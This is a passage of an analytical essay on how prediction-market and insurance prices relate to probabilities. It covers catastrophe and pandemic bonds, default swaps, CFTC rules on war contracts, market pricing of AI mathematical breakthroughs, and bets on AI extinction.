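Suppose a market wrongly settles 5 percent of events that happen as No and 1 percent of events that don't happen as Yes. A $1 contract on an event with an even chance is then worth 48 cents, close to the correct 50. A contract on an event with a 0.5 percent chance is worth 1.5 cents, about three times its probability. One commenter said at least 5 percent of settlements had been wrong in his experience. The post, by contrast, argues that Polymarket would overrule a false report of the Second Coming because letting it stand would do so much damage to its reputation.

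Contracts on wars are more open to dispute over what counts than contracts on elections or football. Traders can disagree about whether a commando raid is an invasion, whether a drone that crosses a border is an attack, and whether a pause in fighting is a ceasefire. Someone may buy YES at 3 cents because an ambiguous incident could count, even if there is almost no chance of a full-scale war. A reader who takes the price as the chance of a full-scale war will overestimate that chance.

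A contract's terms can also make its price lower than the probability of the event a reader has in mind. Suppose a leader has a 6 percent chance of leaving office within a year, including a 3 percent chance of dying in office. If the contract excludes death, its fair price is 3 cents on the dollar, and a newspaper that reports a 3 percent chance of the leader's departure has halved the true figure.

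### US rules on contracts about war, terrorism and assassination

Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) may bar exchanges from listing a contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or an activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule. The Act does not name epidemics, earthquakes or bank failures.

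The CFTC has changed its approach to this power several times. It adopted a rule on the listed activities in 2011, proposed a new one in June 2024, and formally withdrew that proposal in February 2026 (CFTC, 2026). In June 2026 it issued a different proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) describes this as a move from broad prohibition to a review of contracts.

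The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the rule does not ban every contract on the listed activities, but the CFTC expects to find the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest.

A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing. The CFTC sends the exchange its written concerns by day 15, and the exchange can propose changes or safeguards by day 30. Staff may make a recommendation by day 60, the exchange can respond by day 70, and the commissioners can issue an order by day 90. If they issue none, the contract may stay listed. The exchange can request or agree to an extension. The commissioners will weigh the contract's value for hedging and for revealing prices against the risks of manipulation,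 unreliable settlement and misuse of confidential information.

The rule applies when settlement depends on whether a listed activity occurs, how far it extends or what happens within it. A contract on a missile strike clearly qualifies, but a contract on the price of oil does not seem to, even if traders use it mainly to bet on a war. A contract on whether a president leaves office by a certain date is harder to classify because either an assassination or a resignation could settle it.

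After publishing its study, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (2026) urged the CFTC to prohibit contracts on military events. In Congress, the BETS OFF Act would ban betting on war, terrorism, assassination and government actions, and another bill would bar federal officials and staff from trading on nonpublic information about government decisions. In October, the CFTC proposed to write into its rules its claim that it alone, not the states, regulates event contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

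The final rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, in February 2027 at the earliest. It covers exchanges registered with the CFTC. If regulated exchanges stop listing war contracts and offshore ones continue, most prices on wars will come from exchanges where traders are anonymous and token holders decide disputed outcomes.

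## Catastrophe bonds, default insurance and options

Long before Kalshi opened, investors were selling insurance against hurricanes to insurers and governments, against defaults to lenders, and against stock-market crashes to shareholders. In all three markets, buyers usually pay more than the expected loss, often two to five times as much when the event is rare. These ratios are the best evidence on the size of k, the value of a dollar if the event happens relative to its value if it doesn't, although other things affect them too.

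### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster strikes. An insurer or government, known as the sponsor, sets up a separate company that sells the bond and puts the investors' money in safe assets such as government bills. The sponsor pays the company a regular premium, which the company passes on to the investors along with the interest. If a qualifying disaster happens before the bond matures, the sponsor receives some or all of the investors' money. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

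*Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk* (Tomunen, 2019) traces the catastrophe bond market to the 1990s, when Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake left reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, short of capital. Investors now hold more than $66 billion of these bonds, according to *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026).

The sponsor of a catastrophe bond in effect holds YES on the disaster, and the investor holds NO. A premium of 5 percent a year is roughly equivalent to a price of 5 cents on a one-year event contract. But the investor's money earns the safe rate while it is tied up, so lost interest can't explain a high premium the way it can explain a high YES price on Polymarket.

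### From coupon to implied probability

In May 2026 the World Bank issued a $200 million bond that insures Jamaica against hurricanes for four seasons. The coupon is the sum of a safe overnight interest rate, a funding margin of 0.12 percent and a risk margin of 6.75 percent (World Bank, 2026). If the safe rate is 3.7 percent, someone who invests $1 million receives about $105,700 a year, of which $67,500 is payment for the hurricane risk.

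The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a trigger based on a storm's location and central pressure. A grid divides Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm crosses a box with its central pressure below the threshold, investors lose between 30 and 100 percent of their money, with larger losses for stronger storms. The risk modeler, Moody's RMS, put the chance of any loss at 3.86 percent a year and the expected loss, the average over all possible years, at 2.48 percent.

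The risk margin is therefore 2.7 times the expected loss. Dividing the expected loss by the chance of any loss shows that investors lose about 64 percent of their money in an average triggering storm. The 6.75 percent margin would exactly cover such losses if they came in 10.5 percent of years (6.75 divided by 0.64). The price therefore implies a triggering storm about once in ten years, compared with the model's estimate of once in 26. In the earlier formula, a k of about 2.9 would account for the whole gap.

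The trigger rate implied by a catastrophe bond's price depends heavily on how much investors are assumed to lose after a trigger. *An Application of Geometric Riemannian Pricing Algorithm for Valuing Catastrophe Bonds* (2026) estimated that the implied rate for one bond was 9.2 times the modeled rate. The multiple falls to 6.1 if investors recover a quarter of their money after a trigger, and rises to 18.5 if they recover three quarters.

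Jamaica's previous bond, from 2024, paid a margin of 7 percent on an expected loss of 1.5 percent, a ratio of 4.7, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*. Hurricane Melissa hit the island in October 2025, and ten days later the World Bank (2025) confirmed that investors had lost the full $150 million. Seven months after the storm, investors accepted a slightly lower margin on the new bond for a higher modeled risk. The World Bank had changed both the terms and the modeling firm, so the lower ratio doesn't show that investors became less cautious about the same risk.

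### What investors charge on average

Lane and Mahul (2008), in *Catastrophe Risk Pricing*, examined 247 catastrophe bonds issued since 1997 and found that the spread, the yield above the safe rate, averaged about 2.69 times the expected loss. In later data from Tomunen, the mean spread was 7.3 percent and the mean expected loss 2.3 percent, a ratio of 3.2. At the end of May 2026, the spread was 5.72 percent and the expected loss 2.39 percent, a ratio of 2.4, according to the fund manager Plenum, quoted by the trade news site Artemis. Spreads fell in October to their lowest level since 2017 (Evans 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*) and fell again in November (*Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*).

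A single ratio is misleading for the rarest disasters. Bodoff and Gan (2021) point out that the multiple has to vary a great deal to fit the data. Lane and Mahul also fitted a line with a fixed part:

spread = 3.2 + 2.09 × expected loss

with both quantities in percent. The table shows what the line implies.

| Expected loss | Spread on the fitted line | Ratio | k that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
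| 5% | 13.7% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 7.4% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 5.3% | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 8.5 | 8.8 |

The fixed 3.2 points look like a minimum charge for taking on any disaster risk, since a dollar is probably not worth three times as much after a one-in-200-year hurricane as after a one-in-20-year one. That charge makes up most of the price for the rarest events.

The price of the same risk also changes over time. In July 2003 the reinsurer Swiss Re sold a bond with an expected loss of 4.86 percent at a spread of 15.25 percent, and two years later it sold the same risk at 12 percent. In June 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, a bond with an expected loss of 5.04 percent paid a spread of 17.5 percent, and a year later the same deal paid 14 percent. The ratio of spread to expected loss fell from 3.1 to 2.5 in the first case and from 3.5 to 2.8 in the second, while the modeled probabilities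 barely changed.

### Scarce capital, risk aversion and model error

If the premium reflected a high k for society as a whole, natural disasters should make whole economies noticeably poorer. Dieckmann (2011) calculated that disasters would have to reduce investors' consumption by 1 to 3 percent to explain the spreads, in a model where people become much more cautious as they near their minimum standard of living. Tomunen found no systematic effect of disasters on consumption, economic growth, house prices or stock returns in 66 years of data from 13 developed countries.

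Tomunen's explanation (Review of Financial Studies, 2025) is that too few investors can take the risk. Specialist funds hold most catastrophe bonds, and their managers have much of their own wealth in the funds. A big hurricane hardly affects a typical pension saver, but it makes these managers much poorer, so their k is high even if everyone else's is close to 1. Investors worldwide hold hundreds of trillions of dollars in financial assets and could absorb a loss of hundreds of billions if they shared it widely.

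This theory predicts that a bond should pay more if it tends to lose money when the rest of the market does. Tomunen measured this tendency with beta, which is 1 for a bond that moves in line with the market. A California earthquake bond with an expected loss of 1.11 percent had a beta of 1.28, while a Turkish one with an expected loss of 1.47 percent had a beta of 0.08. The theory therefore predicts a premium 16 times as large on the Californian bond, although the Turkish bond had the higher expected loss. Differences in beta explained 71 percent of the variation in expected returns.

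The models could also be underestimating the risk, in which case the spread would be closer to the true expected loss. But losses from the early 2000s to 2018 were close to the models' predictions. If the models had been too optimistic by enough to explain the whole premium, losses as low as those investors suffered would have had only about a 2 percent chance of occurring. A fund manager's August 2026 report on Artemis puts the average loss at 0.84 percent a year, well below the models' figure for the whole market. But US hurricanes account for about 75 percent of the market's exposure, so one very bad season could change that average considerably.

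Some of the premium is therefore payment for bearing risk. Event markets on disasters have less capital behind them than catastrophe bonds, so their sellers could also demand a large premium.

### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold the first pandemic bonds to pay for emergency responses in the world's poorest countries. The table combines the terms published by the World Bank (2017) with the modeled risks in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

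| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New influenza viruses, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, two others |
| Size of bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Margin over the interbank rate | 6.50% | 11.10% |
| Modeled chance of any loss, per year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modeled expected loss, per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Ratio of margin to expected loss | 1.8 | 1.4 |
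| Loss from COVID-19 | 16.67% | 100% |

Artemis lists margins 0.4 points higher, which would raise the ratios to 1.9 and 1.5. Both are lower than the usual ratio for hurricanes, even though a pandemic harms people everywhere and should raise k more than a storm in Florida does. Pandemics are unrelated to hurricanes, so specialist funds may have valued the bonds for diversification. Pension funds bought 42 percent of Class B. The comparison is weaker evidence than the hurricane data because it relies on one firm's model of rare events.

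The trigger for the World Bank's pandemic bonds was much narrower than "a serious outbreak." By June 2019 Ebola had killed almost 1,400 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and spread to Uganda. A payout at that level would have cost Class B investors 60 percent of their money, but the outbreak never met a required growth rate, so they lost nothing. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) notes that the prospectus did not provide for payment at the earliest sign of a pandemic, although the bank's president had spoken of cash going out with the first case of Ebola.

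For COVID-19, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the conditions included at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and 12 weeks since the outbreak began. Cases in the eligible countries also had to be growing exponentially. A first calculation in early April found that they were not, but a second, reported on April 17, found that the condition had been met on March 31.

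Prices moved much sooner. In the last week of February, bids for Class B averaged 45 to 55 cents on the dollar, and by March 2 some were as low as 5 cents. Since the bonds would lose everything if COVID-19 triggered them, these bids imply roughly a 50 percent and then a 95 percent chance of a payout, ignoring the remaining interest. Investors were therefore nearly sure of the result six weeks before the official calculation, but the price was still near 50 cents when the world already had 80,000 confirmed cases.

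The bonds and related swaps paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, after donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums. The loss doesn't show that the model was wrong, because a 9.44 percent yearly risk amounts to about 26 percent over three years. The World Bank did not renew the coverage.

### Default swaps

A credit default swap insures a lender. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. If the premium is 1 percent and lenders lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the implied default rate is about 1.7 percent a year.

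Corporate bond yields include nearly the same premium and give a longer record. *Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (Hull, Predescu and White, 2005) compares the default rates implied by yields with historical default rates. For bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment-grade rating, yields implied a default rate of 2.38 percent a year, while the historical rate was 0.47 percent, a ratio of about 5. For the safest companies, rated Aaa, the figures were 0.67 and 0.04 percent, a ratio of about 17. For risky companies rated B, the ratio was only 1.2. As with catastrophe bonds, the ratio is much higher for rarer events.

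Companies tend to default together in recessions, when investors are poorer, so a k above 1 makes more sense for defaults than for hurricanes. But some of the extra yield pays investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so the ratio overstates k.

Traders also buy default swaps on the US government. In May 2023, before Congress suspended the federal borrowing limit, a year of protection cost about 1.7 percent of the amount insured. After a default, the payout would have depended on the price of the cheapest Treasury bonds, which were trading at about 55 cents on the dollar because interest rates had risen since the government issued them. A buyer could expect about 45 cents per dollar insured, so the premium implied a default probability of roughly 4 percent. Congress suspended the limit in early June and the government paid its debts. This outcome is not evidence against the 4 percent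 estimate, and there have been too few such standoffs to calculate an observed default rate.

### Options on a stock-market crash

A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market falls. An investor can combine two puts into something close to an event contract. Suppose a stock index stands at 100, a put at 70 costs 60 cents and a put at 69 costs 55 cents. An investor who buys the first and sells the second pays 5 cents and receives a dollar if the index finishes at 69 or lower. The question about k is then the same as for a Kalshi contract priced at 5 cents.

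*Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2009) studied one-month puts on the S&P 500 index of large US companies from 1987 to 2005. Puts that paid only if the index fell by more than 6 percent lost 57 percent of their price on average, so buyers paid about 2.3 times what the options returned. But the paper showed that losses this large could easily arise by chance in a standard pricing model with no extra charge for crashes, because the average depends on the few months when the index fell sharply. Even eighteen years of monthly data from one of the world's busiest options markets were not enough to measure precisely the premium on puts alone.

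### Using the ratios to correct a price

When k is 3, about the value for Jamaica's 2026 bond, the earlier formula turns a 5-cent price into a 1.7 percent chance. When k is 1.5, closer to the value for the pandemic bonds, it gives 3.4 percent. Neither correction is reliable for a particular contract, because the ratios combine the effects of risk aversion, scarce capital and model errors. They are still a reason to expect disaster prices to exceed the true probabilities, even where traders are professionals and their money earns interest.

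That expectation depends on the payment keeping its value. Jamaica's $150 million kept its value because Melissa didn't affect the dollar. Swaps on US government debt usually pay in euros, since a US default might also weaken the dollar. A disaster that made every currency worthless would push k below 1, so these ratios can't be applied to insurance against the worst AI disasters.

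## How markets priced jumps in AI capability

Contracts on jumps in AI capability settle in the ordinary way, so their prices can be compared with outcomes, but the record is still small. AI systems passed several famous milestones in 2025 and 2026, but most of these seem to have had no real-money contract. Much of the trading was instead on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. That ranking could stay the same even if every laboratory's models became far more capable, so those contracts could settle the same way with or without a jump.

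### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers (Google DeepMind, 2025), and three former medalists graded OpenAI's.

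People had been betting for years on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad (IMO), through contracts with varying rules and prices. The contract with the most traders, 2,900, was *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, which uses play money. It grew out of a disagreement between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In February 2022 Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky had put it above 16 percent. Manifold also had two smaller questions, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, with 206 traders, and *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, with nine. Kalshi's real-money contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, had drawn $88,019 by about April 2025.

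| What the contract required | Exchange | When | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI won gold | Manifold (play money) | By May 2025 | 82% |
| The same | Manifold (play money) | About a week before the result | 45% |
| An AI reaches a gold score in 2025, reported within a month | Manifold (play money) | By May 2025 | 51% |
| An AI published before the contest reaches a gold score | Manifold (play money) | Early July 2025 | 12% |
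| Two named organizations verify that an AI won gold | Kalshi (real money) | About April 2025 | 30% |

The two systems that won gold at the 2025 IMO had not been released. Traders could judge only released models, which were poor at olympiad problems. One trader complained in the spring that OpenAI's o3 was hopeless at them, and the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9 percent.

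Even so, 45 percent was a reasonable price. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. One more hard problem would have kept both companies below gold. Earlier forecasts were less accurate. According to figures quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in July 2024.

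Polymarket's contract on the same event drew about $1 million from 929 traders, more than ten times Kalshi's total. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, which lists the contract's trades, shows the last buyers paying 0.1 cents for YES, although AI had reached a gold score in July. Someone who foresaw the jump, bought YES and held it would have lost nearly everything. The settlement rule probably explains this. The contract paid only if one of two outside projects, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, showed that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge wanted developers to release the AI as open source before the contest began, and OpenAI and Google had kept theirs private. Yudkowsky had complained about this condition in his exchange with Christiano, because it could stop the claim from counting as true even when the capability existed.

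Polymarket listed the contract again for 2026 with the same two sources. It cost 82 cents around June, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, and 22 cents in August, when total trading had reached only $10,000. AI had already scored gold a year earlier, so doubts about its ability can hardly explain the fall. Yet Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) presented the 22 percent as the crowd's probability that AI would win gold in 2026.

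### Navier–Stokes

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems. One of them asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have listed a contract on the problem.

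The closest substitute for a market price a year earlier is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' estimates of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven problems. Their median answers, collected in August and September 2025, were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. If the 10 percent is spread evenly to the end of 2027, about 4.5 percent falls in the first twelve months, when OpenAI's proof arrived.

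A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was a year or a year and a half from solving one of the problems. One skeptic cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said that June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

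The forecast depends on the question's wording as much as on the mathematics. Clay accepts a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland noticed this and put the chance by 2027 at 2 percent. He gave 40 percent for 2030, about twice the panel's median. Clay cannot accept a solution from September 2026 before September 2028, so on Mayland's reading the 2027 question will settle NO and his 2 percent will earn an excellent score. If Clay takes seven years, as it did with the only solution it has accepted, the 2030 question will also settle NO, more than four years after the problem was solved.

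The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) used a different standard, requiring the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was around 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters there rarely update their predictions, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner.

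No real-money contract on the Riemann Hypothesis seems to have existed either. The play-money questions were tiny, and they again covered a slightly different event. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5 percent about a year before the proof and at 3 percent in spring 2026. Those low prices correctly favored "no", because Anthropic proved the hypothesis first.

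Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* was more relevant. Early in 2026 its 16 traders gave 20 percent to a collaboration between people and AI, 3 percent to an AI model and 75 percent to no proof. A combined 23 percent for the next two years looks far better than Metaculus' forecast of 2035, though 16 people trading play money are weak evidence. The question is also awkward to settle because it requires publication in a prestigious journal and a decision about who found the proof. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting and that it "far outpaced" him near the end.

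### What the laboratories knew

Some people know the date of a planned military raid in advance, but even the people who make an AI breakthrough often don't know when it will happen. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16, a few days before he published. The proof was still unfinished a month before publication.

The Navier–Stokes result came faster still. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a breakthrough on August 15 after almost a year of work. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems and set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had a solution after about 88 hours. By September 7, people at two companies knew a good deal that traders did not. But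 on August 8, a month before publication, OpenAI had not started, so its staff had no inside information to trade on. A price that day could therefore reflect only a judgment about how fast the research was moving.

Laboratory staff do have an advantage in making that judgment. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote after the Olympiad that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else, although the gold medal surprised even many of his colleagues. Companies that worked with the IMO had also agreed to withhold their results for a week or more, so their staff knew the results before the public did. Small markets limited what such people could earn by trading, and a single large order in Kalshi's contract would have moved the price at once.

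People with inside knowledge have traded on an AI question at least once. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* reports that some people who knew about a forthcoming public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI bought shares on Manifold before it came out. The market used play money, and the inside information was about a document rather than an AI capability.

Mowshowitz describes someone asking Claude for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Looking back, it said its biggest error was not asking why anyone would pose that question, since one good reason was that the proof already existed. Sellers of cheap contracts could easily make the same mistake when a sudden bid appears on a quiet contract, because the bidder may know something they don't.

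### Questions written in advance

People remember the Olympiad and the two proofs because they happened, so judging forecasts by them introduces selection bias. Questions written years earlier, before the answers were known, avoid this problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered up to 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

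| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four answers reflected the same opinion about how quickly language models would improve. The ratio on any single question is only between 2 and 4, which is probably closer to the true weight of the evidence.

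The tournament results don't show that forecasters underrate new technology in general, since both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur, but predicting no change did badly on AI.

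Forecasters may have adjusted since then. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025 and finds that the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Most of LEAP's questions have later deadlines, so it has little track record so far.

The 2022 tournament also shows how hard it is to write a question about human-level AI. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The criterion is clear, but forecasters have to predict how Bostrom will use a contested term as well as how the technology will develop. A contract on a company's announcement has a similar weakness, because the company may gain from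 announcing early or staying silent.

### One advance, many contracts

Kalshi lists a real-money contract on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a contract on a resolution before 2028 rose from 5 cents to more than 50, although nobody had resolved the problem. Someone who bought at 5 and sold at 50 made 900 percent without waiting for settlement.

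Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he thinks the old price was too low. He also considers 16 percent too high for a verified answer in the last 37 days of 2026. The move from 5 to 50 cents multiplied the odds by 19. For the Riemann proof alone to justify that, the proof would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP is solved by 2028 as if it is not. Part of the move may have corrected a stale price that few people had been watching.

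A single advance can also settle many contracts. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* had a separate contract for every year from 2026 to 2040, and a valid proof by an AI settles all the later years at once. In autumn 2025 the price was 18 percent for "before 2027" and 91 percent for "before 2040". If Manifold counts the Riemann proof as an AI's, the 14 contracts from 2027 onward, whose average price was 63 percent, all pay. A researcher who treated them as 14 separate results would see strong evidence of underpricing, but all 14 results would come from one proof. Traders were also careless in their pricing, giving 17 percent to a proof before 2026, only months away, and 18 percent to a proof before 2027, although that allowed a full extra year.

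### Bargains or hindsight

These cases could mean that traders underprice jumps in AI capability, which would reverse the usual favorite-longshot bias. Or traders may price AI milestones about as well as anything else, and the famous cases look underpriced because people picked them after they had come true.

Hindsight certainly accounts for some of it, as it did for the election upsets that journalists collected after the votes. The milestones that failed to arrive attract less attention, but a list is easy to start:

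- Google DeepMind did not solve one of the seven prize problems within the year and a half that Hassabis had allowed, which ended in July 2026.
- No AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had put the chance at 1 percent, with 178 traders.
- OpenAI was not the first to prove the hypothesis.
- Neither gold-winning system solved the hardest problem of the 2025 Olympiad, to which Christiano had given 4 percent.

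There were three successes alongside these four misses: the Olympiad gold, Navier–Stokes and Riemann. The seven cases do not measure calibration, because they are not a random sample and most had no real-money price. They do show that low forecasts for AI milestones were sometimes right, even during very fast progress.

Polymarket's technology longshots, which lost buyers about 21 percent per contract, are a broader sample and point toward overpricing. But those data end in March 2026, before the two proofs, and leaving out breakthroughs can mislead because they cause many contracts to pay at once. Suppose an exchange lists 50 AI contracts every year at 5 cents each. Each year there is a 7.5 percent chance of a breakthrough that makes 20 of them pay, and otherwise none do. The true average win rate is 3 percent, so buyers lose 40 percent over the long run. A researcher who studies an ordinary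 year would find that nothing paid and conclude that the contracts are almost worthless, while one who studies a breakthrough year would find that 40 percent paid, eight times the price, and conclude that traders badly underestimate progress.

The 2022 tournament is the best evidence for underpricing because its questions were written before the outcomes were known. It suggests that forecasters looking several years ahead underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. But they had no money at stake, and the few market prices from shortly before an event were much less wrong than the long-range forecasts. Anyone betting on faster progress would also have needed a contract whose rules matched the milestone, and the rules of Polymarket's Olympiad contract apparently did not.

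## What a price on an AI catastrophe could mean

A contract that pays one dollar if AI drives humanity to extinction has a break-even price of zero, however likely extinction is, because nobody could spend the dollar (k is zero). Any price above zero would come from the same factors that kept the contract on the return of Jesus Christ at 3 or 4 cents, such as the interest sellers give up and buyers' hopes of reselling.

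Play-money markets have the same problem. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several such questions on Manifold, including one on how AI would kill everyone if it did. A slow takeover of resources was the favorite, followed by an engineered pandemic. A reader pointed out that traders can't benefit from shares that pay only after extinction, so these markets are effectively polls in which people with more play money get more votes.

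### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects extinction can still gain from a bet if they are paid upfront. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

The economist Scott Sumner commented that the bet was really just a loan. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and Caplan himself described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below that level. A bank that lent Yudkowsky $100 would not be repaid after extinction either, so a borrower should prefer the bet to a bank loan only if the bank charges more than 5.5 percent above inflation, whether they put the risk of extinction at 1 percent or 90 percent.

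Caplan's side of the bet, as the lender, is only slightly more informative. If he could have earned 2 percent a year above inflation elsewhere, he needed about a 65 percent chance of repayment to break even. Taking the bet is therefore consistent with any extinction risk below about 35 percent, although Caplan called the worry "fanciful". Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked about using Caplan's luck to save the world.

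Greg Colbourn made a larger bet of the same kind in 2024. The other bettor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and Colbourn promised to repay twice that amount, plus inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Repayment would mean a return of about 21 percent a year. Colbourn put the chance of extinction before then at about 50 percent, so he roughly expected to break even. The other bettor put it at one in ten million a year and needed only a 60 percent chance of repayment to do as well as in stocks. Since the terms were attractive to both, they aren't evidence of whose estimate was more accurate.

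Colbourn said his main aim was to show that he meant what he said, and several people offered him similar bets. The obstacle was collateral, because a lender wants a guarantee of repayment, but a borrower who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before a catastrophe than someone who never bet. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable, and loans backed by cryptocurrency require collateral worth much more than the loan. Without collateral, the terms also have to cover the risk that the borrower won't repay.

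### Refuge tickets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed trading something that stays valuable until just before a disaster. *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there at any time. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period, and people would trade tickets years ahead. If a disaster became more likely, the ticket price would rise, and holders could sell at a profit while money was still useful.

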